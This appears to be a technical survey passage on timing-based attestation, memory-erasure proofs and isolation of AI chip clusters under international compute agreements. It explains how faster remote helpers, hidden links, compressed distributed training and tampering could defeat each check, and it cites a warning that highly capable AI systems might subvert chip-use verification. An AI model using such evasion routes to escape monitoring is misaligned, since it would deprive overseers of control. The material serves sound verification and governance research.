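For example, suppose the machine needs 1 millisecond and the deadline is 1.01 milliseconds. An equally fast helper has to be within 1.5 kilometres. A helper that is twice as fast can be up to 76 kilometres away, and one that needs no time at all can be up to 151 kilometres away. Only the last figure is a hard bound, because the verifier does not know how fast the helper is.

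The deadline also covers only the answer to this challenge. A helper can still send the machine anything beforehand and do other work for it during the challenge. The test is therefore useful only if producing the answer requires whatever the verifier wants to check, such as unmodified software or a full memory.

### Checksums against the clock

Software attestation is meant to show that a machine is running the right program, without a secret key or special hardware. In SWATT, an early scheme for small devices, the device computes a checksum, a short number that depends on the contents of its memory, and must return it by a deadline. Malware would need extra steps to hide itself during the calculation, which should make the answer late.

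Seshadri, Luk and colleagues applied the method to an ordinary PC in *Pioneer* (2005). Their program computes a checksum of its own instructions, so an attacker who alters the program has to redirect the calculation to an unaltered copy. The fastest attack they found added 0.6 clock cycles to each pass through the program's main loop. The PC made 2.5 million passes in about 49 milliseconds, and the attack added about half a millisecond. The verifier allowed 0.25 milliseconds for the network. It detected the altered program every time, but at one of two test locations it also rejected 5 of 60 answers from the unaltered program.

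If the deadline is 49 milliseconds, a helper that finishes the checksum in 10% less time saves 4.9 milliseconds, so it can be 730 kilometres away. A helper that finished instantly could be 7,300 kilometres away. Extra passes make tampering easier to detect, but they also increase the time that a faster helper saves. Seshadri and colleagues therefore exclude helpers in other ways. They suggest connecting the PC to the verifier by a single cable, or setting the network's switches to deliver the PC's messages only to the verifier. They also assume that nobody has replaced the processor or sped it up.

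*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes a version for Nvidia's A100 GPU. The verifier is a program in a protected part of the same computer's main processor, about 500 nanoseconds from the GPU. The checksum keeps nearly all of the GPU busy for an average of 0.4941 seconds, and the verifier rejects answers that take more than 0.4964 seconds. Adding a single do-nothing instruction to the checksum's loop was enough to exceed this limit.

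Even with that precision, the test cannot rule out help from a faster GPU elsewhere. A GPU that took half as long would save about a quarter of a second, enough for a message to reach any place on Earth and return, even through glass fibre. Ivanov and colleagues assume that the GPU under test is the fastest one available to the adversary, which becomes harder to justify with each new generation of chips. The version that detected one extra instruction also lacked a planned defence, in which the program rewrites parts of itself as it runs. With that defence, the GPU reached only 75% of its peak speed, which left an attacker room to add instructions.

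Schulz and Wachsmann (2011) propose linking the checksum to a physical fingerprint of the device, which a helper would not have. As with the GPU fingerprints that Tee and Happel tested, this works only until somebody learns to imitate the fingerprint.

More recent work aims for evidence instead of proof. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes sending a GPU puzzles that occupy its memory or the circuits that AI programs use most. A GPU that is secretly busy with something else should answer late. The method does not depend on trusting the GPU or the computer it is in, because attackers have repeatedly broken the protected areas that a system like SAGE relies on. But the paper calls its measurements "heuristic indicators of usage" and does not claim that the method withstands every adversary. The procedure can also subtract an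 allowance for network delay, and a machine with a connection faster than the allowance assumes could use the spare time to get help.

### Filling the memory

In a proof of secure erasure, the verifier makes a device fill its memory with new data, leaving no room for malware, and then checks that the data is there. Earlier versions failed if the device could pass the verifier's questions to another computer that had kept a copy of the data. They therefore required the device to be cut off from everyone else, for example by jamming its radio or putting it in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

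*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaces this requirement with a deadline. The paper's simplest protocol has four steps.

1. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, divided into m blocks of w bits each.
2. The verifier picks a block at random, sends its number and starts a timer.
3. The device looks up the block and returns it.
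4. After r such rounds, the verifier accepts if every block was correct and arrived on time.

As in a distance-bounding protocol, the slow work happens before the timer starts. The device then only has to look something up, so the deadline can be much shorter than in Pioneer.

The security proof allows for a helper that has all the random data, unlimited memory and unlimited computing power, and that can rewrite the device's memory between rounds. The helper's only limitation is that it is more than cΔ/2 away, so it cannot receive a question and return the answer in time, and the device has to answer from what it already holds.

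Suppose malware occupies y bits, leaving the device M = mw − y bits for the verifier's data. For any given contents of those M bits, the device's answers to the m possible questions spell out one string of mw bits. There are only 2^M possible contents, but the verifier could have sent any of 2^(mw) strings. The device can therefore have every answer right for at most a fraction

2^M / 2^(mw) = 2^(−y)

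of them. For one kilobyte of malware, this is 2⁻⁸¹⁹². In every other case at least one block is wrong, and a more detailed count shows that the number of wrong blocks is usually almost as large as the number that the malware displaced. Rewriting the memory between rounds does not help. Each question is random and independent of the others, so the helper can do no better than load the same contents every time.

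For example, suppose a device has 100 kilobytes of memory in 256-bit blocks, and 6 kilobytes of malware remains in it. By this proof, the device passes each round with a probability of at most about 94.4%. The chance that it passes 121 rounds in a row is below one in 1,000.

Sending that much data can take a long time over a slow connection. In a second protocol, the verifier sends only a short seed. The device uses it to compute many numbers, called labels, each a hash of earlier labels, and stores m of them. The labels depend on one another so that a device that has discarded some must compute a long chain of hashes to recover them, and the deadline must be too short for this. Bursuc and colleagues calculate that 112 rounds would be enough for the device in the example, if the attacker never relies on lucky guesses. Unlike the first protocol, this one assumes that the hash behaves like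 a random function and that the device can compute only a limited number of hashes per round.

A third protocol saves time by using shorter chains, of 16 hashes for example.

Even with a deadline of one microsecond, somebody still has to make sure that there is no accomplice within 150 metres of the device. The verifier also has to know which device it is testing and how much memory that device has. Malware could have copied any key in the device, so Bursuc and colleagues suggest identifying the device another way, such as by sight. A device with a hidden extra memory chip could store both the random data and the malware. Even a clean device can be infected again after the test.

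In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) ran all three protocols on small devices, with a laptop one metre away as the verifier. They used 71 rounds, enough to show that a device had erased 90% of the tested memory, with at most a one in 1,000 chance of the verifier being fooled. With the best hash for each device, a run took 7 to 31 seconds. Showing that 99% had been erased would have taken hundreds of rounds. They overwrote only a reserved area of 2 to 8 kilobytes, because overwriting more might have destroyed the program doing the erasing.

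The experiment measured running times and included no helper. Its Bluetooth connection would have been much too slow to rule one out. Each timed round on the newest device took about 93 milliseconds, judging by the total time minus the time spent filling the memory. In that time, light can travel to a helper 14,000 kilometres away, which is more than the Earth's diameter, and back. Rounds would have to be about 1,400 times faster to rule out helpers more than 10 kilometres away.

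A loose deadline also weakens the third protocol when there is no helper. The same device can compute 16 hashes in less than a millisecond, so with a millisecond to spare, it might be able to discard labels and recompute them when asked. Faster radio links would solve both problems, and distance-bounding hardware shows that such links are possible.

### Groups of AI chips

The same test is harder to apply in a data centre, where the nearest helpers are in the next rack. According to Ivanov and colleagues, an A100 takes about 250 to 500 clock cycles to read its main memory. At 1.4 billion cycles per second, this is at least 180 nanoseconds, long enough for light to reach a helper 27 metres away and return. A helper at that distance could therefore reply as quickly as the chip if it needed no time to find the answer. No deadline that an honest chip can meet will rule out help from other machines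 in the same room. The verifier would have to treat the whole room as one prover and fill all the memory in it at once.

An AI chip also has much more memory than a sensor. If a chip has 80 gigabytes, 6% of it is nearly 5 gigabytes, enough to hide a great deal of software. If malware displaces just one megabyte of the verifier's data, each random question has about a 1 in 80,000 chance of being about a missing block, so the verifier needs about 550,000 rounds to have a 99.9% chance of noticing. At 10 microseconds per round, this would take a feasible 5.5 seconds, but the chips would have to stop their other work and reload their data afterwards.

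Timing can more easily show that declared chips are close together. If 1,000 chips each pass a distance-bounding test with a limit of one microsecond, all their keys are within 150 metres of the verifier. But, like a location check, the test can't show that nothing else is connected to the chips, because a cable to another data centre wouldn't change their answers or the timing.

Hidden links matter because training a large AI model usually takes many chips working together. An international agreement might set a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes as the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Groups of chips below the threshold could then run without restriction, as long as nobody could combine them.

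*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips. Chips could exchange data quickly within a pod but only slowly with the outside. Inspectors could enforce this with special network equipment, visits and cameras, without reading the owner's code or waiting for new chips. The limits would restrict some legitimate work. A pod might be able to serve users who exchange text with a model, but not users who send it images or video.

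How slow the outside link must be depends on how often the pods need to exchange data. Suppose several pods are training a model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of updates is 200 gigabytes. Suppose also that each training step takes 10 seconds, not counting the exchange of updates, and that the pods wait for each exchange to finish.

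| Link speed (bits per second) | Time to send 200 GB | Slowdown if pods exchange after every step | Slowdown if pods exchange every 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 4 seconds | 1.4 times | 0.04% |
| 10 billion | 2.7 minutes | 17 times | 1.6% |
| 1 billion | 27 minutes | 161 times | 16% |
| 100 million | 4.4 hours | 1,601 times | 2.6 times |

A link of one billion bits per second, which many homes have, would make the first kind of training hopelessly slow but would barely slow the second. Exchanging updates less often may make the model learn less from each step. Compressing the updates would reduce the delays further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies progress in this kind of distributed training as a weakness of the plan. It warns that even data centres with only hundreds or a few thousand chips may need monitoring, because their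 owners could combine them. A limit on link speed that is strict enough today could therefore become too loose if training methods improve.

For other purposes, an even slower link is enough, because a person outside can direct a computer with a few words of text, and a helper's advice may be just as short.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a way to build the limit into the chips. If chips encrypted all their messages to one another, the system could verify which chips were connected and restrict how many could join a group. The restriction would depend on the chips' resistance to tampering, as do the keys used in location checks.

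### Barriers that last

Because distance isolates machines on Earth for only milliseconds, keeping a computer isolated for days requires physical barriers.

| Barrier | What it blocks | What has to remain true |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding | Radio signals | The shield has no gaps, and no undeclared cable passes through it |
| Inspection and cameras | Undeclared machines and cables | Inspectors can recognise them, and nobody adds any unseen |
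| Sealed enclosure | Changes to the machine inside | Nobody can open the enclosure without leaving evidence or destroying the machine |
| One-way link | Messages in one direction | There is no other route in that direction |

Every condition in the last column can stop being true. For example, a door seal can wear out, a contractor can install a new cable, or an inspector can take a bribe. Somebody therefore has to keep checking these conditions, which isn't necessary for the speed of light because it doesn't change.

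An AI data centre needs a lot of power and cooling, so its shielding must have openings for cables and pipes, which inspectors also have to check. Cutting the power would be simpler to verify, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it feasible within a year. But it would stop all legitimate work, so the survey suggests it only for emergencies or periods of transition.

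The survey proposes sealing each AI chip in a box with a secure processor. The processor would control which other chips the AI chip could communicate with, and the box would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with the box. Rival governments would all have to trust both the box and the processor, and the survey estimated in 2025 that development might take a couple of years. It warns that the methods it describes for checking how chips are used are unlikely to withstand subversion attempts by highly capable AI systems. A clever adversary would defeat the box if it found an unexpected way in.

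A one-way link has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If the transmitter is on the isolated computer's side, the computer can report its results but cannot receive advice through the link. The opposite arrangement does not prevent outside help, because it lets the computer receive updates but not send anything out. In both arrangements, neither end can use the link to confirm that a message arrived. The hardware enforces the link's direction, but it does not stop help from arriving over other cables.

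Timing can reduce the area that inspectors have to search. In the erasure protocol, shortening the deadline from one microsecond to 100 nanoseconds would reduce the search radius from 150 metres to 15. The inspectors then have to keep that area clear only during the test. For a cluster of AI chips that runs all year, they have to look for helpers as well as cables, which can lead anywhere.
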